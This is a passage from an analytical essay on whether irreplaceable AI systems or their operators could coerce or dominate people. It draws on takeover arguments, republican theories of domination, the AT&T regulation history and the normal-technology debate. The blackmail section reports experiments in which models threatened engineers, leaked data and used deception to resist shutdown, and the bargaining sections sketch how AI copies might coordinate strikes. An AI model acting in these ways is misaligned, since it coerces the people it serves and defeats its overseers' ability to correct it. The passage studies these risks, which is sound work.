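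The example assumes an accident from which society recovers. If the accident could end human civilisation, the loss would be far greater than ten years' output, and stopping might be well worth even a fifth of each year's income. The drift argument is therefore most convincing when the danger is moderate or uncertain, because people who were sure that a machine was about to kill them would have little reason to worry about the cost of switching it off.

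### What a system would need in order to bargain

A system that made demands would need aims that differed from its operator's. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, sets out the usual argument for expecting such aims. Developers may deliberately build systems that choose their actions to promote a goal, because such systems are useful, or training may produce them by accident. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so almost any such system has some reason to seek them. Developers also don't yet know how to ensure that a system's goals are the ones they intended.

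How much a system would seek depends on the scope of its goal. Bales compares two stock-trading systems. One has to advise on a single trade within the next minute, and the other has to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit. The first has almost nothing to gain from conflict with its operator, while the second could always use more time, more computing power and fewer restrictions.

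The system would also need to be able to stop working and withstand the operator's response. Unlike human strikers, who can go home, a striking AI system would still be on the operator's chips, and the operator could delete it, retrain it or restore an earlier version. Under the earlier bargaining formula, an electricity company got 100 when its users would be ruined without it and its lines had no other use. An AI system that would sit idle if talks broke down would get the same. If the operator would delete it instead, and deletion would set its aims back by, say, 150, then s = −150 and it would get (100 + 100 − 150)/2 = 25, even though users need it just as badly. A self-sufficient system, which could maintain its own machines, would risk much less if talks broke down.

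In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people could keep this hold over very advanced AI. He notes that nobody has proved that such AI can be controlled, and he argues that full control is impossible. He reports general agreement that shut-off mechanisms and restricted environments are temporary measures at best. But he deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. His argument gives little reason to think that a less capable system, the kind that would still need something from people, could survive an ordinary shutdown.

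One copy of a system achieves nothing by refusing to work if the operator can start another copy that will. Many copies would have to stop together and reject any offers made to them individually. Copies of the same model might find this easier than human workers do, since they tend to respond alike to the same situation. But copies in different jobs have different instructions and information, and a copy running a payroll may receive no sign that another has stopped running a port. If several developers sold equally good systems, the rival systems would also have to strike, or users would switch to them. Bales thinks such alliances would depend partly on what people could offer the systems, and on whether AI systems had better ways of cooperating with one another than with people.

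People would also have to believe the threat. They would have reason to doubt it if carrying it out would hurt the system more than backing down. A system whose goal was to run factories well, for example, would defeat its own purpose by closing them. A system could make its threat more believable by first withdrawing some minor service. It would also have to tell people what it wanted, since engineers would treat an unexplained stoppage as a fault and repair it. But a nervous operator might give in without any threat, just because the system looked capable of retaliating.

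### The blackmail experiments

The most direct evidence that AI models will use threats comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave the model access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model would often try to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

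In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger set of tests covering 16 leading models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. According to The Decoder, each model worked as an autonomous email agent in a simulated company, where it had access to sensitive data and could send messages without human oversight. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to expose the affair unless the manager stopped the shutdown, although nobody had prompted it to act maliciously. Lawfare described a version in which the system's instructions also gave it the goal of promoting American interests. In that version, a shutdown would also have ended its work on the assigned goal.

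Leading models from the major companies chose blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when the test combined a conflict of goals with the threat of replacement, according to VentureBeat. Some models also leaked defence blueprints, and in the most extreme scenarios they took actions that could have led to someone's death. The same models would normally refuse harmful requests. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' view that finding this behaviour across developers pointed to a general risk from AI agents rather than to one company's methods.

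Anthropic itself emphasised that it had limited the models' choices to force a decision. Willison called one of the scenarios "particularly contrived". Critics object that putting a model in a fictional company with a secret in front of it and no easy alternative can show what it is able to do, but not how often it would do this in ordinary work. The 96 per cent rate applies only to that scenario, and nobody knows how often a deployed system would encounter anything like it.

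The criticism extends to all research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn language. They thought the ape researchers had been too quick to see human traits in animals and had relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that AI researchers could learn from these mistakes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quoted harsher judgements from David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI czar, who said the methodology was flawed and designed to grab headlines, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who wrote that most papers on scheming skipped basic scientific rigour.

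A post on the forum LessWrong, *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, defends artificial tests on the grounds that researchers need to know which situations lead to which actions, and can find out only by trying situations that might bring out dangerous behaviour. Even an artificial situation shows how a system acts in one case. This is a good reason to run the tests, but they don't show how often systems behave dangerously in real use.

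Rare situations can still matter if a system is used heavily enough. If one task in a million resembled the blackmail scenario, a system that performed a billion tasks a day would encounter about a thousand such situations daily. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a society that depended heavily on AI could not dismiss a result just because the scenario was unusual.

*Thought Branches* (October 2025) used a finer classification of how models respond to a shutdown scenario. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified each response by its main strategy and scored its resistance from 0 to 10. The strategies were acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. Deception included impersonating the chief executive to cancel the shutdown and sending the person responsible a fake message about a personal emergency. A model that did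 this would be resisting without bargaining, because the victim would never know there was anything to negotiate, so only the veiled threats and explicit blackmail count as attempts at coercion.

All these tests used models from 2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, so the rates may not apply to current systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions affecting outside organisations.

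### From one manager to a whole society

The blackmail tests provide little evidence about irreplaceability, because the company in the scenario was about to replace the model. If the company had been unable to manage without it, the model might have had no shutdown to resist. The model's power came from a secret that a dismissed human employee could have used just as well, and nobody in the scenario feared that the work would stop.

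Blackmail also works best against one person. The manager could have given in without telling anyone, which a whole society could not do. An AI system that handled a government's correspondence might learn secrets about hundreds of officials, and could perhaps control a ministry by threatening a few of them. But each new victim might report the threat, and one report could lead the operator to shut the system down before it had gained much.

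To test the larger claim, researchers would have to see whether many copies of a model could agree on a demand without being noticed, keep refusing to work while engineers tried to restore the service, and hold to the demand for weeks. The blackmail experiments instead measured how a model handled one conflict in a simulated office. They provide some evidence that a model can use a threat to pursue an aim, but very little about whether models can withhold work or coordinate. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence for one step as support for a whole path to catastrophe, and the gap between the two is particularly large here.

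### Whether powerful systems would take power from people

Bales asks whether people would lose power if AI systems acquired a great deal of it, a question he thinks earlier writers neglected. He distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, which one party can gain without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients gain years of healthy life.

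AI systems might still want power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building competitors. These motives apply only to systems of moderate strength. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might already be too strong to need them. The earlier bargaining example had a similar upper limit, beyond which an operator had better uses for its capacity than serving the public.

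Even in the Goldilocks zone, force might not be an AI system's best way to get what people could offer. Countries often trade for one another's products because war is expensive even for the winner. People would probably retaliate against a system that attacked them, and they could use the AI systems they still controlled or ally with others.

Bales cites economists who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners can raise it, because each country then relies less on peace with any one partner. He suggests that trade might do the most to prevent conflict if there were only one advanced AI system. This somewhat complicates the case for having many suppliers, because rival systems make each system easier to replace but may also give it other partners to trade with if it comes into conflict with people.

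Peaceful trade would not necessarily leave people free. Critics have accused the international financial institutions founded at Bretton Woods, and China through its Belt and Road Initiative, of using economic ties to wield power over other countries. AI systems could perhaps do the same to people. Bales thinks that anyone who expects this needs to explain how and why it would happen, since the argument that AI would take control by force doesn't cover it.

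People could also lose power to a system that did not aim to control them and might never demand anything from them. A system with an unlimited goal might take so much land, energy and material that people could no longer build decent lives. Bales calls this incapacitation. He uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. In one of his examples, people keep most of Earth's resources, perhaps because AI systems would lose too much to human weapons if they attacked, while the systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

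Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, and notably weaker otherwise. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could make the world too complex for people to influence, so his doubts don't extend to the drift that Kaczynski described.

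Bales is also less doubtful about power that its holder never uses. If AI systems became sufficiently capable and numerous, ran armies and economies, and used that position to gain wealth and political power, they could plausibly control people at will. He thinks people would then probably be dominated in Pettit's sense, even if the systems left them alone.

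## The view that even a benevolent system would be a master

The idea that AI systems could dominate people while leaving them alone comes from a much older argument about slavery. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), named for a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome, holds that a slave with a kind owner is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. Philosophers have since asked whether people living under a friendly and very powerful AI would be in the same position.

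The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gets better at reading his owner's moods and pleasing him, and so suffers less interference every year. If freedom meant being left alone, he would be growing freer, although the owner's rights over him haven't changed. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated." In another example, an empire barely governs one of its colonies. The colonists win independence and elect a government that passes more laws than the empire did. They now face more interference, but few people would say that independence had made them less free. Republicans conclude that freedom depends on what others are in a position to do to someone, whether or not they do it.

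### Pettit's conditions for domination

In Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense if the more powerful party can choose it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled", and he illustrates why with an example. Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, even if she pleads for it sooner. When Bob refuses her a drink, he interferes with her, but he is not her master because he is following her instructions. Pettit thinks a state can hold power over its citizens in roughly this way, provided they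 have an equal share in controlling it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which makes a republican case about AI, accordingly describes freedom as both more and less than the absence of interference.

A master's good character makes no difference on this view. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit discounts self-restraint because the master could abandon it. Domination shrinks only when something external stops the master from interfering, or when an inner obstacle as disabling as a deep neurosis keeps the master from choosing to interfere.

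Critics object that counting the mere power to interfere as domination makes domination far too common. A gentle giant would dominate most of his neighbours because he could overpower them, and a gifted talker would dominate gullible people because he could persuade them to hand over their savings. Marilyn Friedman suggested counting only actual or attempted interference, in which case an AI that left everyone alone would dominate nobody. But that definition would also exclude a wife who avoids her husband's anger by flattering him, and many feminists want a theory that counts her as dominated.

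Dorothea Gädeke offers a different solution, which ties domination to a person's standing in society. An escaped slave who robs an elderly slaveholder has the man at his mercy for a moment, but the robber still ranks far below his victim in law and custom. By Gädeke's test, whether an AI dominated people would depend not only on its ability to hurt them but also on whether laws and customs had given them a lower status. A future in which people kept their legal standing but could not defend themselves would therefore count as domination under one theory but not the other.

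### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that computers, once in control, might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Many researchers have responded by trying to ensure that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would leave the main problem unsolved. His argument, which relies on Pettit's theory, runs roughly as follows:

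1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, whatever its intentions.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way, because it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. People living alongside a friendly superintelligence would therefore be unfree.
5. Freedom is so important that people have strong reason to avoid this.
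6. If AI research carries a real risk of producing a superintelligence, people therefore have strong reason to stop research that might lead to one.

The comparison with pets supports the second premise. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner allows. Dogs and cats also work to please the people who feed them. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence in the same way, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Pettit's informal test of freedom is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks nobody could face a superintelligence that way.

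Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only when it was in people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI instead ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes. Sparrow agrees that AI can often serve as a tool for human goals. But he points out that a democratic government has to do more than listen, because citizens who remain unconvinced can ultimately overthrow it, which they could not do to a superintelligence.

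Sparrow also argues that people would not be free even if a developer guaranteed that the AI would never want to harm them, because it could still do so if it wanted to. Freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as an agent. He also worries that its fixed idea of what is good for people might be wrong.

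This last possibility is a larger exception than Sparrow suggests. If an AI were incapable of choosing to harm people, Pettit's theory would give no reason to call it a master. The question would then be who could alter its design. An operator who could remove the limits with a software update would have the power that the AI lacked, and would dominate everyone within the AI's reach.

The case for stopping research also depends on how much freedom matters compared with everything else. Sparrow writes that the benefits of superintelligence would have to be spectacular to justify the loss, and he allows that people might sometimes do well to accept life as an AI's pets. He has no firm opinion on whether superintelligence is likely, so his conclusion is conditional. His argument also supports a general halt better than a halt by one laboratory, since people would still have a master if a rival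 built the system.

### Luck's reply

The philosopher Morgan Luck thinks much depends on whether Sparrow is right about the best case. Most people board a plane despite a small chance of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds of a crash. If Sparrow's argument succeeds, it would similarly rule out building a superintelligence, however low the risk of catastrophe.

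Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates the argument and tests it on God, whom philosophers have long discussed as an agent much more capable than people. He borrows a deliberately minimal definition from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a being could intervene in the world even if it never does.

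Each of Sparrow's reasons also applies to God. God's goodness wouldn't give people control over his power, and people could neither overthrow him nor look him in the eye as equals. Luck also answers Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine with fixed limits would be an agent. Most readers cannot want to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents, and few philosophers think God's inability to want anything wicked prevents him from being one.

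Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many people to find this unacceptable, so he looks for a premise to reject.

| Step in Luck's version of Sparrow's argument | Luck's response |
|---|---|
| People should want to be free. | Rejects it as stated |
| If so, they should not want anything to dominate them. | Accepts it as following from Pettit's definition of freedom |
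| They should therefore not want anything to exist that could interfere arbitrarily in their choices. | Does not challenge it |
| A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily. | Finds no difference from God that would defeat it |
| So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. | No longer follows |

In place of the first step, Luck proposes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning free but still open to domination for the right reasons. The right kind of master would leave people as much freedom as possible and interfere only when interference was morally right. For example, Luck thinks it would be wrong for this master to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

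Luck's main example compares two futures. In both, technology makes people decadent and so protective of their luxury that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or soon will. In the first future, their own AI cannot act against their interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against their interests, and it stops the attack. He thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

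Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. He uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and doesn't claim that adults are like children.

### What the dispute turns on

Sparrow and Luck agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. They disagree about whether people should want to be free, and in particular whether losing freedom to the right kind of master would be bad. Luck concedes that such an AI might be bad, but not because it reduced people's freedom.

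His examples don't quite support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar objection about parents by distinguishing the value of a relationship from that of each part of it. Family life is valuable as a whole, but laws on children's rights improved it by reducing parents' arbitrary power. Further limits might destroy family life altogether. That would be a good reason to stop, because freedom is one good among several and others sometimes outweigh it. So a friendly superintelligence might be worth having even though people would lose their freedom.

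The example of the aliens is also weak because republican freedom never included a freedom to attack others. A law against murder doesn't enslave citizens who share control of the law. A republican can therefore agree that something should be able to stop humanity's fleet, but would want that power to be accountable to everyone it affected, including the aliens, and Luck's AI is accountable to nobody. Luck could reply that no shared court would exist when the fleet was about to leave, and that an unaccountable rescuer is better than none. That may be true in an emergency, but it is a weak reason to accept a permanent master in advance.

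People would also need to know whether an AI was the right kind of master before they lost the power to remove it. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, a two-page reply by Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), calls his approach highly problematic if people understand how such an AI works, and even more so if they don't. The comparison with God hides the difficulty of judging whether an AI is good, because Swinburne's God is good by definition. A developer would have to infer an AI's goodness from tests and past behaviour, and a mistake could be permanent.

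When people can't follow an authority's reasoning, such as a doctor's or a central bank's, they often base their trust on its results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that this would work for a superintelligence with a role in government. Its actions might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

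Rost then asks whether a legal right to overrule the system would prevent domination. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and they understand its work well enough to know when they should. A legislature with the same right over a superintelligence might be unable to tell when to use that right, or to enforce its decision. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform an institution by replacing its officials or narrowing its powers. Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

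Several safeguards that normally work independently could also fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to a committee that can judge its performance. If nobody can judge a superintelligence's performance, people will struggle to understand its reasons, hold it to account and contest its decisions. Rost considers the objection that this result is rigged because he applies standards from democratic theory to a system defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. He also allows that some of the difficulty may be technical. If better tools made the system's reasoning intelligible, citizens could at least judge its justifications.

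Rost's argument makes Sparrow's third premise more plausible for an AI far beyond human ability, but it doesn't establish the premise for a system that people can still inspect and switch off, however much they rely on it.

### Where irreplaceability comes in

Sparrow's argument implies that even a superintelligence nobody needed would dominate people if it could overpower them at will. To find out what irreplaceability adds, we need an account of domination that includes dependence.

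Frank Lovett gave one in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). He argued that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. His account has three conditions:

- **Dependence.** Leaving the relationship is costly. A worker who can easily find an equally good job depends little on the present employer.
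- **Unequal power.** The other party has more power over the person than the person has in return.
- **Arbitrariness.** No effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain that power.

The conditions come in degrees, so the following comparison is approximate.

| Case | Cost of leaving | Balance of power | Reliable public constraints | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
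| Regulated water company | Very high | Favours the company over any household | Mostly present | Low |
| Irreplaceable AI under private control | Very high | Strongly favours the operator | Absent | High |
| Irreplaceable AI under enforceable public rules | Very high | Strongly favours the operator | Present while enforcement works | Low while enforcement works |
| Easily replaced AI under private control | Low | Favours the operator | Absent | Low |

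A household can seldom change its water company without moving house, and nobody can live without water, so Lovett's first two conditions are clearly met. But in England and Wales, the law forbids water companies to disconnect a household for not paying its bill, though they can sue for the money. The household still depends on the company, but the company has little arbitrary power over it.

Suppose that a private operator runs an AI system that a country's hospitals cannot do without, and that the operator may change its terms or drop a customer whenever it likes. Leaving would be about as hard for the hospitals as losing its water supply would be for a household. Unlike a water utility, however, the operator could choose which hospital loses the service without explaining why. It would therefore dominate the hospitals. If the AI were an agent that its operator could no longer control,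 the AI would be the master instead.

If public rules guaranteed the hospitals' service and an independent court enforced them, the operator could no longer withdraw the AI at will, even though the AI would be no easier to replace. Lovett's account requires both dependence and arbitrary power, and irreplaceability creates only the dependence. In the last row of the table, the operator has no rules to follow, but it can't dominate its customers, at least not through that service, because they can switch to an equally good one tomorrow.

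Philosophers disagree about who has to control the rules. In his early work, Lovett required only that the rules be public and reliably enforced, even if the powerful had written them for their own benefit. He accepted that a regime like apartheid might cease to dominate its victims if it strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still oppress them. Pettit requires that the people affected by the rules share control over them.

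On Lovett's view, an operator that wrote its own terms of service would dominate its users less if it submitted to a court that enforced those terms, but on Pettit's view the users would still have a master. A published statement of principles that the operator could rewrite at will would not be enough on either view.

Philosophers also dispute whether domination requires unequal power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lovett had dropped this condition by 2022, after Andreas Schmidt argued that two equally skilled gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at will, dominate each other. The philosopher Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees, because he thinks that to complain of domination is to complain of unequal status. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* explains that the dispute might seem unimportant because equals can keep each other's power in check by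 threatening to retaliate.

The disagreement matters if an AI system could shut down a country's hospitals while the government could destroy the system's data centres. On Schmidt's view, their threats would subject people to domination even if the threats kept the peace. On MacRae's view, people's complaint would instead be that they live in danger at the discretion of an equal.

Irreplaceability can also make an operator's power arbitrary indirectly, by weakening enforcement. A regulator that relies on an AI system, like the finance ministry in the earlier example, may drop a fine if the operator threatens to stop work. The rule would formally remain in force, but the operator could again do as it pleased.

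## The view that this is ordinary dependence with ordinary remedies

On Lovett's account, hospitals that cannot manage without an AI system still escape domination if enforceable public rules guarantee their service. Sceptics of the claim that operators could dictate terms think governments can write such rules, because they have done so before. Railways, telephone networks and electricity companies became indispensable while private owners ran them. Governments responded with competition law, price limits, duties to serve anyone who paid and, in many countries, public ownership.

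### How the United States restrained its telephone company

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies started in the United States. AT&T, which had grown out of Bell's company, owned the best long-distance lines. It refused to connect many of these rivals and bought others. Under pressure from federal antitrust lawyers, it promised in December 1913 to let independent companies use its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors without official approval. The promise was only a letter from a vice-president to the attorney general, and in 1921 Congress weakened it by exempting approved telephone mergers from antitrust law. AT&T eventually ran about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

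In 1934 Congress imposed firmer duties through the Communications Act, which required companies that carried interstate calls to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, to charge just and reasonable rates, and to answer to a new federal commission. In 1974 the government sued to break up AT&T. The two sides settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. Long-distance prices fell as competitors took business from AT&T, although many households paid more for local service.

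The US government brought its antitrust case against AT&T even though it depended on the company. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop the suit because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network, but the department continued. A regulator that depends on an AI system might likewise be willing to fine the system's operator.

AT&T kept within the law after automation had taken away much of its workers' power to interrupt service. It still needed its customers' money and had to obey the courts. In April 1919, telephone operators in New England went on strike and stopped most calls in the region for nearly a week, until they won higher pay. When some 675,000 telephone workers struck for about three weeks in August 1983, automatic exchanges still connected most calls.

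The remedies took a long time, however. Seventy years passed between AT&T's first promise and its break-up. During that time, AT&T had no army and no better use for its wires than carrying its customers' calls.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species that would escape human control as it became more intelligent.

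Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a very capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. An AI system that could run a national grid very well has no power over the grid until somebody connects it to the controls.

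Engineers already have many ways to limit what a system can do. They can give it only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because either the person would approve everything without checking or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI systems. If they are right, an operator would still employ many people who could refuse an order, and nobody would have the fully automated workforce that Forethought's scenarios require.

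Proponents of this view expect businesses to keep people in control mainly because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among developers of self-driving cars, for example, Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But this reasoning applies only to systems that fail. Writers on coups worry about an AI workforce that carries out its owner's wishes perfectly, which would make excellent business sense.

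Adoption also takes time. Factory owners gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to rebuild their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals had reason for caution, because the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which the doctor would do only after suspecting an infection.

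They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI has improved a great deal since then. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to unfold over decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that a technology on the scale of electricity seemed fairly abnormal even if its effects took decades.

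Slow adoption gives legislators and regulators time to act, so it is a good answer to people who expect a sudden takeover. It is a much weaker answer to the worry that people will lose the ability to manage without AI. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity, and they cannot run without it today. Kaczynski's argument also assumed that people would hand over decisions gradually. A society that took half a century to forget how to work without AI would be just as dependent as one that forgot quickly.

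Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and would need a separate study. Forethought's main routes to a coup involve the armed forces, so *AI as Normal Technology* leaves much of that argument unanswered. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a company could grow so large that its mistakes might bring down civilisation before the market punished it. They consider this concentration of power a bigger problem than accidents, and it is one of their reasons for wanting AI to be widely available.

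### What the sceptics have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Restricting AI to a few companies would reduce competition and leave many users exposed to the same faults. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, including open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed. People who mainly fear operators and people who mainly fear the systems therefore want opposite policies on this point.

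In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on limits outside AI systems, which an AI couldn't remove by improving its own design. They therefore doubted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, would lead to superintelligence. They added that if their view was wrong, it was probably entirely wrong.

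The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their confidence about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI was normal at all, and he thought its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who didn't cause them, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They fear that a government that restricts each new model will end up deciding what companies may build and researchers may publish, which would make the government itself an operator.

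Kapoor and Narayanan make two large concessions in that reply. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. American governments have also done badly at resilience, which requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to improve ordinary government, but their case now depends on an improvement that they admit has barely begun.

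In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework was correct unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made future effects unlike past ones. He said he took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by AI agents.

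The original 2025 essay held that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies, but Kapoor and colleagues now write that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". They still believe that human organisations will set the pace, but they now also want to reform the institutions that are supposed to apply the ordinary remedies.

### Keeping somewhere else to turn

An operator's threat to stop a service can coerce people only if users have no adequate fallback, the operator can withstand the stoppage, its staff or machines would carry out the order, and no authority could prevent it. Each proposed remedy addresses only one or two of these conditions.

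Buying from several independent companies gives users a fallback if one of them makes demands. Forethought recommends this for military AI in particular, because systems from different developers can also monitor one another. It further suggests that no single person should direct enough military systems to stage a coup.

Contracts with several providers don't help if the providers all depend on the same chips, cloud company or government. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading models from either OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself. The Trump administration had made both companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, so a customer with contracts at both still could not have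 used either company's leading models for defense.

Users may also find it too costly to switch. Despite his scepticism, Narayanan co-wrote an essay in July 2026 on the risk that AI companies will lock in their business customers. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their work, includes the essay.

An open-weight model removes the operator's ability to withhold the service, because a developer cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. Hugging Face turned to Chinese models. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort.

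In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at no more than a few months. That gap is small enough to protect an accountant who loses access to a leading model, but perhaps not someone whose opponent has the newer model. Users also need chips and electricity to run an open-weight model, and developers can stop publishing new versions. An open-weight model could even contain a hidden loyalty, although more people could look for it than in a closed model.

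Publication is also dangerous, because criminals can copy the file too. Forethought would therefore share different abilities with different people. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone, while tools for finding security flaws should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Several government bodies should oversee military abilities without spreading them widely. Employees and outside auditors should have access to AI that does AI research, because otherwise a few insiders could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that nobody else could detect.

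Older methods can protect users even if every AI supplier stops providing service, but only if those methods are tested and people still practise them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite navigation. The Academy was able to resume because some people could still teach the subject.

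A fallback can be worth keeping even if nobody uses it. In the earlier bargaining example, an operator with another use for its machines took 120 from users who had lost their older methods, but only 70 from users who had kept them. Keeping those methods therefore saved users 50 in every round of bargaining. If it cost them 10, they would still gain 40.

No single firm has much reason to pay that 10. A firm that keeps its bookkeepers bears their full cost, but if the operator charges all its customers the same price, every other firm shares the benefit. So a government would probably have to require fallbacks or pay for them. Fallbacks can also fail through neglect. During a stoppage, a hospital may discover that half its nurses have never opened the binder of paper procedures, or that the hospital now treats three times as many patients as paper can handle.

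### Owning the system or a share of its income

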